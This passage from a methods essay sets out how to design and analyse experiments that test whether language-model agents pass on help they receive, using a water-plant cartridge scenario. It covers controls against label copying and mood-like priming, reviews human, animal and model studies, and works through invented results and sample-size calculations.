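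They also compared the models' average internal activity at the start of answers with and without each behaviour. The more the two averages differed in direction, the more the behaviour tended to persist (a rank correlation of 0.78). This suggests that persistence depends on more than surface wording, but it doesn't identify which part of the history a model is responding to.

Carry-over can also occur between very different tasks. In *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini agents took part in a simulated social network or economy, then took a test of cognitive biases with their memories intact. Compared with agents with fresh memories, those from the social network showed more favouritism towards their own group and a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Those from the economy placed more value on things they already owned and were less averse to losses. Kuroki and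 colleagues ran the experiment three times, and several of the changes were statistically significant.

The test offered different choices from the simulations, so none of the agents could have scored differently just by repeating a move. In another experiment, the settings were more closely related, and the topic and role clearly carried over. Agents alternated between a simulated stock market and a social network discussing Amazon's new shops. Some began to post about Amazon's shares, and one introduced itself as a stock trader.

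Kuroki and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the bias shifted because experiencing real gains and losses made agents more attached to their assets. These explanations are plausible but untested. An agent with a carried-over memory also has a much longer prompt than a fresh one, so a fair comparison would include an agent with an equally long but irrelevant memory.

A partner-replacement study from October 2026 found that a habit an agent formed with one partner often persisted with a new partner and ended when the agent's memory was wiped. Such carry-over is therefore a realistic concern in tests of upstream reciprocity. The controls below change the record or the decision so that copying and reciprocity predict different results.

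### Swapping the labels

The simplest control makes the word that stood for help in the first encounter stand for withholding it in the second. In the water-plant test, the gift passage can give the manager's options letters:

> On Tuesday the manager of the Halden plant had two options: K, let you have 6 cartridges, or M, keep them. She chose K.

In half of the runs, the agent's decision then uses the letters in the same way:

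> You have two options: K, ship 3 cartridges to Corrie, or M, store them.

In the other half, it reverses them:

> You have two options: K, store your cartridges, or M, ship 3 of them to Corrie.

An agent that repeats the letter answers K in both versions, so it helps Corrie only in the first. An agent that reciprocates ships the cartridges in both, so it must answer with a different letter in each.

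The windfall arm should also contain the letters, but no giver. For example, the crate could turn up in bay K while bay M is empty. If the agent then picks K more often than M, the letter is influencing its choice even though nobody chose anything before it.

Suppose agents in the gift arm ship 75% of the time when K means ship and 45% when K means store, and the windfall arm averages 50% over the same two versions. Copying the letter appears to raise the gift arm's rate by about 15 points in the first version and lower it by about 15 in the second. Averaging the two versions removes most of this effect and gives a rate of 60%, 10 points above the windfall arm. A tester who used only the first version would have reported a difference of about 25 points, most of it due to copying. Averaging is less reliable when shipping rates are close to 0 or 100%, because copying then has room to move them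 in only one direction.

Experimenters should also swap the letters, so that Halden's manager chooses M in half the runs. They should swap the order of the options too, because an agent might copy the position of her choice. In the passages above, she takes the first option listed.

An agent can also fail this test by overlooking the new meaning of K. If it answers K to help Corrie, its reply looks exactly like copying. The tester should therefore ask fresh copies of the model to read the full prompt and state what each letter would do. If many get it wrong, the tester can instead label the options with ordinary words and reverse the roles of those words.

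The same control would suit Leng and Yuan's eight-model study. If the option numbers were shuffled, a model that copied them would show no reciprocity on average, while a model that responded to what A had done would keep its score.

Swapping labels controls only for label copying. An agent that reasons "she gave cartridges, so I will give cartridges" would also pass this check, and telling it apart from an agent that reciprocates still requires the observer arm.

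### Changing the amount and the form of help

An agent can copy numbers as easily as words. If Halden's manager gives the agent 4 cartridges and the agent sends 4 to Corrie, it may have copied the number, or it may be passing on as much as it received, which would be a valid form of reciprocity.

A tester can distinguish copying a number from passing on the same amount by changing the unit. Suppose the agent starts with 9 cartridges, receives 4 more, and then chooses how many boxes of two to ship. An agent that copies the number will ship 4 boxes, or 8 cartridges. One that passes on the amount it received will ship 2 boxes, and one that divides its 13 cartridges as evenly as it can will ship 3. Because each rule gives a different answer, the tester can count how often each answer occurs instead of looking only at the average.

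Experimenters can also check for copying by including a number in the passage that has nothing to do with anyone's generosity, such as the bay where the delivery arrived, and varying it between runs. If the agent ships 5 boxes more often when the bay is number 5, part of its answer comes from the bay number.

Changing the numbers can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to copying. Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in their game by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok's cooperation still ranged from 27% to 91%, and every other model's changed too. A tester who changes the size of the gift therefore has to change the windfall to match, and should compare gifts and windfalls only at the same size.

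The form of help can change too. In the previous section, the agent lent a mechanic after seeing a gift of cartridges. Here it is better to change the help the agent receives and keep its decision the same, so that the baseline rate of shipping stays comparable. Halden's manager could send her mechanic to restart the agent's failed pump, and the agent would then decide whether to ship 3 cartridges to Corrie. In the matching windfall arm, the pump restarts by itself. The agent holds 13 cartridges in both arms.

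When the favour is a pump repair, the agent has no gift of cartridges to copy, so an agent that only repeats acts should ship equally often in both arms. An agent that reciprocates should still ship more after the mechanic's visit. If the gap between the arms disappears, the earlier gap may have come from copying, but the agent may also value the repair less than 6 cartridges. The tester could ask fresh copies of the model how many cartridges the repair is worth, which would help in choosing a favour of similar value.

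### Putting neutral text between the encounters

Another way to weaken copying is to put unrelated material, such as a page of maintenance records, between the gift and the decision. The same page goes into every arm, and it must not contain the option labels, the relevant numbers or any act of giving. If the agent repeats phrases because it has just read them, the difference between the gift and windfall arms should shrink.

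Reciprocity might also shrink, because the gift is further back in the prompt and a model that has just processed a page about valves may give it less weight. The carry-over in Simhi's conversations weakened when the topics changed, so a smaller gap after neutral text doesn't show what was carrying over.

The result is more informative when the labels are also swapped. Suppose adding a page of maintenance records reduces the difference between the two label versions from 30 points to 5, while the average gap between gift and windfall stays at 10. The added distance has then weakened the copying of letters but not the response to the gift. If both fall together, the whole passage may just have less effect on the agent.

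Adding a page also makes the prompt longer, which could itself affect the agent. The tester can put the page before the gift in half the runs and after it in the other half. Every agent then reads the same text, and only the distance between the gift and the decision differs. The tester can check the saved context to see whether the extra page has pushed the gift out of it.

### Editing a saved first encounter

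When the agent has taken an active part in the first encounter, no two runs will have quite the same history. The tester can avoid this by saving the context at the end of one encounter and starting many second encounters from that point, each with a different version of the record. Any difference in how the agent treats Corrie must then come from the edits or from chance. Repeating this with several dozen saved encounters helps keep one unusual conversation from skewing the result.

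Suppose the agent and Halden's manager each had to decide whether to help the other, and both chose to help. The table lists the tendencies that could still lead the agent to give more to Corrie under each version of the record.

| Record the agent reads | Copying words or labels | Repeating its own move | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrased | No | Yes | Yes |
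| Without the agent's own move | Yes, from the partner | No | Yes |
| Without the partner's move | Yes, from itself | Yes | No |
| Without either move | No | No | No |
| Deleted | No | No | No |

The paraphrase has to report the same events without using any word, number or label that the agent could repeat in its answer to Corrie's case. For example, "She chose K, giving you 6 cartridges" might become "Thanks to her decision, your plant could run for almost a week longer". The tester should write the paraphrase, for the reasons given earlier about summaries, and should check that fresh copies of the model can still identify from it who helped whom. If the gap remains with the paraphrase, literal copying is an unlikely cause.

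Removing one side's move from the record at a time is a way to test for the partner and own-move effects in text. If the agent stops helping Corrie when its own earlier help is removed, it was probably repeating itself. If it stops only when Halden's help is removed, it was responding to its partner, either by reciprocating or by imitating her.

Other details can reveal the moves even after the tester removes them. In Han's game, the four possible penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and each resulted from only one pair of moves. An agent that read "your penalty was 2" could work out that both players had cooperated. The tester therefore also has to remove payoffs, thanks, complaints and any later remark that makes sense only if somebody helped. If a gap remains after both moves are removed, the most likely explanations are an overlooked clue or the emotional tone of the remaining text.

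Deleting the whole record is the least useful control for telling reciprocity from copying, because both explanations predict that the effect will vanish. An agent can copy a move only if the move is in its context, and it can reciprocate a gift only if the gift is there. The October 2026 finding that wiping memory ended a habit, and the contrast between fresh and carried-over memories in Shachi, therefore show that the record matters but not which part of it matters. Paraphrasing the record is more informative because it removes the original words, which literal copying needs, while keeping the gift, which reciprocity needs.

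## Checking for mood-like priming

A paraphrase removes the words an agent could copy, but a gift is usually still pleasant to read about. The agent might then ship cartridges to Corrie because the text is pleasant, in which case it would also ship them after reading pleasant text in which nobody helped it. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who may help a stranger because somebody has helped them or just because they are in a good mood.

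### Cookies, a coin and a broken computer

In experiments published in 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin gave some people cookies and arranged for others to find a dime in the coin return of a public telephone. Both groups were more likely to help somebody afterwards. The extra help from the cookie group could have been upstream reciprocity, because a person had handed out the cookies, but nobody had given away the dime. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), which summarises the coin experiment, 88% of those who found a dime helped a stranger who had dropped an armful of papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing.

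The dime corresponds to the crate in the windfall arm, and on these figures ten cents raised helping by 84 percentage points. Later experiments make that hard to believe. FORRT's replication database entry *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* covers a follow-up by Levin and Isen that used a lost letter. When Weyant and Clark repeated it in 1976, people who had found a dime were no more likely to post the letter than people who hadn't. *Feeling Good and Helping* reports two more field studies of an unearned reward, which did not support the link either. An effect of 84 points should still appear when the test changes from dropped papers to a lost letter, so the original figure is probably far too high. Good luck may still make people a little more helpful.

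Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno separated gratitude from general good mood in *Gratitude and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). Participants did a tedious computer task, and then the computer appeared to break down. An accomplice posing as another participant fixed it, which saved the participant from repeating the task. Other participants had no breakdown and watched a funny video instead. Later, somebody asked each participant to help with a long, dull questionnaire.

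Participants whose computer had been fixed spent longer on the questionnaire than those who had watched the video, whether the accomplice or a stranger asked for help. A general good mood doesn't explain the difference, because the video had also put people in a good mood.

In a further study, before the stranger asked for help, the experimenters reminded some participants of who had fixed the computer. Among those participants, the extra help for the stranger faded.

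The reminder tests for mood because people often lose track of where a feeling came from. Someone who still feels warm when a stranger asks for help may take the warmth as a response to the stranger. If the experimenter has just mentioned the repair, the participant connects the feeling with the person who made it, and the feeling no longer makes them more willing to help the stranger. A participant following a rule such as "I was helped, so I should help" would have no reason to stop helping, because the reminder states the fact that the rule depends on and should, if anything, strengthen it. So participants probably helped the stranger because of a feeling they had not traced to its source.

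### Monkeys, children and rats

Animals and young children also pass on what they receive, which suggests that doing so requires neither social norms nor complex reasoning. In *Give What You Get*, Leimgruber, Ward and colleagues (2014) tested four capuchin monkeys and a group of four-year-olds (the paper gives their number as 31 in one place and 48 in another). Each monkey or child received something from one companion, then moved to the other side of the apparatus and chose what a different companion would get. The options were a good reward (a grape for monkeys, four stickers for children) or a worse one (a piece of spinach or one sticker). The chooser got the good reward either way.

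Monkeys passed on a good outcome 80% of the time and a bad one 75% of the time. Children passed on a good outcome 70% of the time and a bad one 72% of the time, so they chose the kind option 70% of the time after kind treatment and 28% of the time after unkind treatment.

Leimgruber and colleagues favour a simple rule, "give what you get", though they note that basic good or bad feelings could produce the same pattern. They consider gratitude unlikely in capuchins, which largely fail tests of taking another's perspective. But the experiment lacked a group that received nothing, so it can't show whether the grape made monkeys kinder or the spinach made them less kind. Every chooser had just seen one of the two options selected, so imitation could also explain the results. The 22 monkey trials came from only four animals.

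Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, used a better control. They trained 19 female rats to pull a stick that brought an oat flake to a neighbour but not to themselves. Each rat spent five days with partners that pulled for it and another five days with partners that didn't. It got the same number of flakes in both periods, because the experimenters let it eat them after an unhelpful partner had left.

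A day later, each rat met a new partner. It typically pulled 0.86 times a minute if its earlier partners had been helpful and 0.71 times if they had been unhelpful, a difference of about 21%. Rats alone in the cage pulled only 0.29 times a minute, so the presence of another rat also affected how often they pulled. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a later review, reports the effect in females but not in males. *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity* found it in a group of 11 dogs, which pulled about as often for strangers as for dogs that had helped them.

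Food can't explain the rats' behaviour. Rutte and Taborsky also think imitation is unlikely, because the rats had learned to pull long before and had last seen another rat do it a day earlier. Mood is harder to rule out. Rats with an unhelpful partner couldn't reach the flakes until the session ended, which may have frustrated them, but the frustration would have had to last until the next day to explain their behaviour.

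The found coin doesn't fit the first section's definition of generalized reciprocity, because no A helped the person who found it. Rutte and Taborsky nonetheless describe it as a typical demonstration of generalized reciprocity in people.

### Gratitude as part of reciprocity

A feeling can be the mechanism of upstream reciprocity rather than a rival explanation, because the definition leaves open what happens inside B. In Bartlett and DeSteno's experiments, the repair made people grateful and gratitude made them more helpful, so gratitude was the mechanism. Cheerfulness after a video or a lucky find is a rival explanation, because it has nothing to do with a benefactor. The bad feelings that Gray, Ward and Norton measured in people treated greedily could also be a mechanism, though FORRT's *Paying it forward* records a failed replication of their paper.

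The participants' behaviour fits the definition of upstream reciprocity, because without the repair they would have helped the stranger less. It fits even though they had apparently mistaken gratitude towards one person for goodwill towards another, and stopped passing help on once they were reminded whom they were grateful to. Given the effect of the reminder, we should expect people to pass help on less when the benefactor is fresh in their minds.

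If a language model becomes more helpful after somebody has helped it, and an internal state mediates that change, the state is part of how the model reciprocates. But if the same state rises just as much after the model reads a description of a sunset, the effect is mood-like priming.

### What pleasant or unpleasant material does to models

A mood-like effect would follow the tone of the text, so a cheerful account of the cartridges arriving would lead to more shipping than a flat account of the same event. It would occur even if no one had helped the model, and it would spread to unrelated choices, such as how highly the model rates a mediocre hotel. Existing experiments establish parts of this, mostly on small or older models.

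*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading a few sentences before a game affects how much GPT-4o-mini agents contribute. Two agents read three sentences about unity, including "we are family", and two read three about personal gain, including "I want to profit". The four agents then got $20 each and chose how much to pay into a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before they shared it equally. Over ten games, the agents that had read about unity paid in about 65% of their money, and those that had read about personal gain paid in about 30%.

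That experiment had no neutral group, but in another of the study's experiments, agents with the same $20 and no such sentences paid in about 35%. If the two experiments are comparable, most of the effect came from the unity sentences.

Nobody had helped these agents, so the result shows that a model can become much more generous without being helped first. It is less clear that tone was responsible, because one of the unity sentences, "mine is also yours", comes close to telling the agent to share.

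The effect of a label also weakened over time. In a five-round game run by Sreedhar and colleagues, contributions fell from 75% in the first round to 55% in the fifth among agents who read the name "Teamwork Game", and rose from 30% to 45% among those who read "Taxation Game". Sreedhar and colleagues interpret this as priming that fades, as it does in people. But each group contained agents who had read different names, and all agents learned the outcome after every round, so they may have been adjusting to one another.

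Pictures can also affect how often models cooperate. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, showed six models pictures of kindness or selfishness before they chose a move in a prisoner's dilemma. Five of the six defected more often after the selfish pictures. Qwen 2.5 VL, for example, defected about 30% of the time after kind pictures and 38% after selfish ones. LLaMA 3.2 defected 79% of the time after both.

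The results for Pixtral-12B show why the baseline matters. The model defected 63% of the time after kind pictures and 73% after selfish ones, but only 37% when it saw no picture. A tester who compared kind pictures with no picture would have concluded that kindness makes this model selfish. Ong suggests that any picture may distract some models. A test that uses a passage of good news therefore needs a neutral passage of the same length as its baseline, because removing the passage changes more than the tone. Pictures of people helping also give the model an example to imitate, so even the difference between kind and selfish pictures may not be due to mood-like priming.

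#### Changing the model instead of the text

Researchers can also try to induce an emotion without writing anything emotional in the prompt, using a technique called activation steering. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of events that had made people angry, happy, afraid and so on, and found how the activations for each emotion differed from those for the others. They then added that difference to the activations while the model was making a decision.

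They applied it to 23 models with at most 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, in seven kinds of game. They measured how far the answers moved as a share of the available range. For a model's answer y on one item, with R the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, the shift is

shift = |y with steering − y without steering| / R

Lin and colleagues compared steering towards emotions with a control in which they added a random direction. In the smallest Llama model, answering without written reasoning, the average shift in choices was 0.346 with emotional steering and 0.349 with random steering. Random steering also moved the other models' choices about as far as emotional steering did, so the size of these shifts is not evidence of a powerful effect of emotion.

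The emotional directions did differ from the random ones in which way they shifted the models' choices. Lin and colleagues also scored each shift as positive if it went the way research on people would predict and negative if it went the opposite way. The Llama model averaged 0.039 with emotional directions and −0.004 with random ones. This is some sign of a human-like effect, but the effect is only about a tenth of the total movement. In Gemma 3 4B the effect was practically zero, although the model's choices moved a lot.

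Lin and colleagues conclude that emotion systematically affects strategic choices. Their random control supports a weaker claim, that disturbing a small model changes its choices and that, in some models, emotional disturbances shift them slightly in a consistent direction. Tests that use text need similar caution. If an agent behaves differently after a moving story, the tester has to show that an equally vivid but unemotional story doesn't have the same effect.

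Written reasoning made the models more sensitive to steering in 18 of the 23 cases. Ong found the opposite with pictures. Asking the models to reason step by step removed about three quarters of the difference between the effects of kind and selfish pictures in Qwen, and nearly all of it in Pixtral. The results possibly differ because a model can use reasoning to disregard an irrelevant picture, whereas Lin and colleagues kept the steering on while the model reasoned. A tester should therefore run the controls below with the same reasoning settings as the main test.

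#### A partner's expression

A display of emotion can also influence a model because it carries information. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with computer-generated faces. Cooperative partners looked happy after both players had cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model. Competitive partners showed the opposite emotions in those situations. Whether a smile was a good sign therefore depended on what had just happened.

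The first experiment used Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In an analysis that combined these models with human players from an earlier study, cooperation averaged 54.6% with partners who showed the cooperative expressions and 43.6% with those who showed the competitive ones. The partner's strategy had a much larger effect than the expressions. In the second experiment, with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the expressions had no overall effect. When de Melo and colleagues analysed each model separately, only Gemini 3 responded to them. These newer models reason at length before answering, but they also differ from the older ones in training, and each played only 10 games per condition, compared with 39 for each older model.

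In their written explanations, the models often describe the face as a clue to the partner's next move. If these explanations are accurate, the models were inferring what the partner would do, and a pleasant tone need not have made them more cooperative in general. The water-plant test avoids this ambiguity because any warmth comes from Halden's manager, and Corrie's manager has no move to predict. A tester who uses a two-sided game for the second encounter should keep C's messages neutral.

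### Five controls

The controls below all keep the agent's final stock at 13 cartridges. The predictions are for an agent with only one of the two tendencies.

| Control | Mood-like priming predicts | Reciprocity predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Good news with no helper | More shipping than after neutral news | No change |
| Help reported in bare numbers | The gap between gift and windfall closes | The gap remains |
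| Warm words with no benefit | More shipping than after neutral words | No change |
| Reminder of the source | The gap shrinks, if the model behaves as people do | The gap remains or grows |
| Unrelated task | Answers shift there too | No change |

#### Good news with no helper

The windfall arm already has a gain without a helper, but its wording is flat. The tester can add something pleasant that nobody did for the agent:

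> On Monday you had 7 cartridges. The manager of the Halden plant was away. On Tuesday 6 more turned up in an unmarked crate, and that evening brought the loveliest sunset anyone in the town could remember.

The neutral version ends with "and that evening the sun set behind the hills at about twenty past seven". Both endings can go into the gift passage as well, which gives four groups. Suppose they ship at these rates:

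| | Lovely sunset | Ordinary sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Gift from Halden | 64% | 58% |
| Unmarked crate | 57% | 51% |

To find the effect of tone, we compare the two sunsets with the source of the cartridges held fixed:

tone effect = [(64 − 58) + (57 − 51)] / 2 = 6 points

To find the effect of the gift, we compare the two sources with the sunset held fixed:

gift effect = [(64 − 57) + (58 − 51)] / 2 = 7 points

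A tester who compared only a warmly written gift with a flatly written crate would have credited the gift with the full difference of 64 − 51 = 13 points, although nearly half of it comes from the sunset.

The news must not change what is at stake, and it must not be a kindness from someone. Heavy rain would be welcome in a drought, but it might make filters less important. Somebody grants a pay rise, and an agent might want to pass that kindness on.

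If a passage about a sunset has no effect, the agent may be insensitive to tone, or the sunset may be less pleasant to read about than the gift. The tester can have fresh copies of the model rate how pleasant each passage is, then choose good news with about the same rating as the gift. Equally pleasant passages may still affect a decision differently, so it is better to try several kinds of good news than to rely on one.

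#### Help reported in bare numbers

Another approach keeps the help and removes the warmth. The gift passage becomes a stock record:

> Mon: stock 7. Tue: +6 from Halden (manager's decision, no payment). Stock 13.

In the windfall arm, it reads:

> Mon: stock 7. Tue: +6 in unmarked crate (Halden's manager away, no payment). Stock 13.

If the ordinary passages produce a gap of 7 points and the records produce none, tone is a plausible cause of the original gap. But the agent may also have read the record as a routine transfer between plants, which gives a reciprocating agent no reason to respond. The gap would then disappear even if reciprocity had caused it. Fresh copies of the model should be able to tell from the record that Halden's manager chose to give the cartridges away and got nothing for them. If they can't, the record fails to convey that there was a gift, so it changes more than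 the tone.

If the gap remains when the gift is reported in plain stock records, that is good evidence against the simplest kind of priming, in which friendly words alone produce the gap. It doesn't rule out mood-like priming, because a gift is good news even when reported drily. The comparison with the sunset helps with this, since the sunset is good news without a gift. Stock records also make the numbers more prominent, so a tester who lets the agent choose an amount should check whether it is copying them.

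#### Warm words with no benefit

Here the agent gets a friendly letter from Halden's manager, and finds the cartridges by itself:

> On Monday you had 7 cartridges. On Tuesday the manager of the Halden plant wrote to say how much she had enjoyed reading about your plant, and wished you a wonderful week. That evening you found 6 more cartridges that had been at the back of your own storeroom since last year.

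In the neutral version, she writes to say that her plant's postal address has changed. If the agent ships more after the friendly letter, mood-like priming is a natural explanation, because a language model produces text that fits what came before, and a generous decision may fit a friendly exchange better than a stingy one would.

However, a kind letter is itself a small kindness, so an agent that ships more after reading one may be reciprocating it. This control would then count reciprocity as priming. To keep the warm tone without the kindness, the words can come from a source that isn't addressing the agent, such as a cheerful verse on a calendar. If the agent ships as much after reading the calendar as after reading the letter, it is responding to the words.

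The letter can also backfire if the agent has read that the manager has cartridges to spare, because good wishes may seem hollow without any cartridges. The passage above therefore doesn't mention her stock.

#### A reminder of the source

Bartlett and DeSteno's reminder is easy to copy. Just before the decision, the prompt adds a sentence:

> Remember that 6 of your 13 cartridges came from the manager of the Halden plant.

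In the windfall arm, the sentence says that they came from an unmarked crate.

The reminder is the weakest of the five controls for a model, although it was very informative with people. It works on people because they can feel grateful without thinking about why. A model has the source in its context the whole time, so there may be no confusion for the reminder to clear up. Friendly words could influence the model's output even when it doesn't mistake where they came from, and then the reminder would not reduce mood-like priming.

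The sentence also mentions the gift again, close to the decision, which could strengthen reciprocity or imitation. An agent might take "remember" as a hint that it ought to repay somebody, or that the source of the cartridges shouldn't matter. A smaller gap would be some evidence of an effect like the one in people, but the tester would learn little about tone if the gap stayed the same.

A reminder about the tone may work better. In every arm, the tester could tell the agent that the software rewrites all weekly reports in a cheerful style. This gives the agent a reason to disregard the cheerfulness but not the facts. The tester would compare this reminder with a sentence of similar length about the software rewriting all reports in a standard format.

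#### An unrelated task

A general shift should also appear in a choice that has nothing to do with helping. Fresh copies of the model read the gift or windfall passage, and then do this task instead of deciding about Corrie:

> Rate this hotel from 0 to 10. The room was clean. The lift was slow. Breakfast ended at nine.

Higher ratings after the gift would suggest that the passage has made the model's output more favourable in general. Such broad carry-over is possible, since the scores of Kuroki and colleagues' agents on unrelated choices changed after a simulation.

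The task must not give the agent a way to help anyone. Marking a student's essay would be a poor choice, because a reciprocating agent might give a lenient mark as a favour. Predicting whether a colleague will keep a promise would also be a poor choice, because an agent that has just read about a generous manager has some evidence that people in this story behave well. Its greater optimism could be a sensible inference rather than priming.

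Finding no shift is informative only if the task can detect one. The tester should first show the model a strongly cheerful passage and a strongly gloomy one, and check that its rating of the hotel changes. If it doesn't, the tester needs another task. Even a task that passes this check may miss a narrower effect, where friendly text makes the model more generous without raising its hotel ratings. Two or three different kinds of task are more likely to detect a general shift.

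#### Asking the agent how it feels

Asking an agent for its mood, to see whether the answer predicts its choice, can change the choice. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had models observe an unfair division of points between two other players and decide whether to give up some of their own points to punish the player responsible. Models that first rated how pleasant or unpleasant their emotional state was, and how intense, punished more than those that did not. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5 and two DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

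In the water-plant test, a mood question before the decision could create a link between tone and shipping. If the question influenced the decision more after a gift than after a windfall, it could also create a gap between the two arms. A tester who wants mood ratings should get them from fresh copies of the model that never make the decision, and treat them as describing how the model writes about the passage.

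## Analysing the results, with a worked example

With the controls for tone added, the tester has giving rates from six arms. These rates are easier to interpret if the tester has written down beforehand what each explanation predicts. For each tendency, the table shows whether an agent with only that tendency would ship cartridges to Corrie more or less often than in the no-event arm.

In the observer and helped arms, Halden's manager chooses option K to give her cartridges away. When the agent decides in these arms, K means "ship", except in the last column, where it means "store". In the arms without a giver, K means "ship" in half of the runs and "store" in the other half.

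| Explanation | Windfall | Good news | Observer | Helped | Helped, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Level | Level | Level | Rise | Rise |
| Mood-like priming | Level or small rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Cross-partner imitation | Level | Level | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Carry-over copying of the letter | Level | Level | Rise | Rise | Fall |
| Own-move persistence | Level | Level | Level | Level | Level |
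| Response to gaining cartridges | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Learning the custom | Level | Level | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Recalling published experiments | Possible rise | Possible rise | Possible rise | Rise | Rise |

Own-move persistence predicts no change because the agent has no earlier move to repeat. Holdings are also equal, but an agent might still respond to having just gained 6 cartridges. The prediction from recall depends on which study the model recalls. For example, a model that recalls the found-coin experiment might ship more after finding a crate.

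These six arms can separate two explanations only if the explanations have different rows. Imitation and learning the custom have identical rows, so to separate them the tester also needs the runs that state the region's giving rate.

| Comparison | Separates | Leaves joined |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall and no event | Response to the gain from reciprocity, imitation, copying and custom | The gain and the mild pleasantness of reading about it |
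| Good news and windfall | Priming from response to the gain | Priming and recall |
| Observer and windfall | Imitation, copying and custom from reciprocity | Imitation, copying, custom and priming |
| Helped and observer | Reciprocity from imitation, copying and custom | Reciprocity, recall, and any extra pleasantness in being the one who benefits |
| Helped and labels swapped | Copying the letter from every other explanation | All the other explanations |

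### Six invented results

Suppose that a tester runs each arm 500 times and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Arm | Runs ending in a shipment | Rate | Points above no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 225 | 45% | 0 |
| Windfall | 235 | 47% | 2 |
| Good news, no helper | 250 | 50% | 5 |
| Observer | 275 | 55% | 10 |
| Helped | 300 | 60% | 15 |
| Helped, labels swapped | 290 | 58% | 13 |

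Helped agents shipped cartridges 15 percentage points more often than agents to whom nothing had happened. The 95% interval is 9 to 21 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the rate was also 10 points higher in the observer arm, where Halden's manager helped somebody else, so the case for reciprocity depends on the remaining 5 points.

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. For the difference between two rates, each from n runs, it is

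standard error = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With rates of 0.60 and 0.55 and 500 runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 5-point estimate, from −1 to 11 points. The data therefore neither establish nor refute reciprocity, since the interval includes both zero and a rise of 9 points, about what Chuan and Zhang found in people.

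Whether being helped adds anything to watching depends on the difference between the helped and observer arms, which is 5 points with a standard error of 3.1 and so is not statistically significant. A tester who only compared each arm with the good-news arm could wrongly conclude that being helped matters and watching doesn't. Helped agents shipped 10 points more often than good-news agents, which is statistically significant (p = 0.001), while observers shipped 5 points more often, which is not (p = 0.11).

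The label swap gives clearer evidence. If copying the letter had caused the whole 15-point rise, agents would have shipped about 30% of the time when K meant "store", because copying would have lowered the rate from 45% by the same amount. They actually shipped 58% of the time. The estimated effect of the letter is half the difference between the two helped arms, or 1 point, with an interval from about −2 to 4. Copying the letter therefore explains little of the rise, though agents could still be copying the act of giving.

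The effect of priming remains unclear. Observers are 8 points above the windfall arm, and pleasant text could account for all or none of that difference, because the good-news arm is 3 points above the windfall arm with an interval from −3 to 9.

### Why the parts need not add up

The 15 points cannot be divided into 2 for the gain, 3 for good news, 8 for watching a gift and 5 for being helped, because these add up to 18. The sum is too large because a passage about a generous manager is also pleasant to read, so the 3 points and the 8 may partly measure the same thing. Without the good news, the other three add up to 15, but they would do so whatever had caused the rates, because the windfall and observer rates are each added once and subtracted once.

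Causes can also overlap in the helped arm. Suppose that reading about a gift would raise shipping from 45% to 55%, and that being helped would do the same if it could happen without the example. If both would change the agent's choice in the same runs, the rate with both is still 55%. The helped and observer arms then don't differ, although being helped would have raised the rate by itself.

One factor can even reverse another's effect. Han and colleagues found that telling Claude Haiku 4.5 it was cooperative, rather than selfish, raised its cooperation by 21 points at the eight larger payoff levels but lowered it by 22 points at the two smallest, so no single number describes the instruction's effect. Similarly, in the worked example, being helped added 5 points for agents that had read about a gift in this story, but that figure may not measure the effect of reciprocity more generally.

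### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs needed in each arm depends on the two rates the tester wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a general formula for language-model evaluations. It reduces to this one when the answers are yes-or-no, the arms are separate, and each prompt gets one answer.

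For the 44.7% and 54.1% that Chuan and Zhang observed, the formula gives the number quoted earlier:

7.84 × 0.4955 / 0.094² ≈ 440 runs per arm

For 55% against 60%, it gives

7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 runs per arm

*Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, uses a slightly different approximation that gives nearly the same answers, 443 and 1,534. The second test needs a much larger sample because the required size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the expected effect quadruples the sample.

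The invented experiment was therefore too small for the comparison that matters most. With 500 runs per arm, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points and could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

The tester shouldn't keep adding runs until the interval excludes zero, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely. A new test with a size fixed in advance is safer. It should be large enough to detect the smallest effect the tester would care about, since the true effect may be smaller than the 5 points observed.

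### Why 500 answers may not be 500 pieces of evidence

These calculations assume independent runs. If the tester sends one prompt to the model 500 times, with no memory between runs, the answers are independent samples of how the model responds to that prompt. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating such answers as if they came from separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes intervals too narrow. All 500 answers are responses to the same details, such as the name Corrie or the number 13, so they can't show whether the result would hold with a different name or number.

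The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

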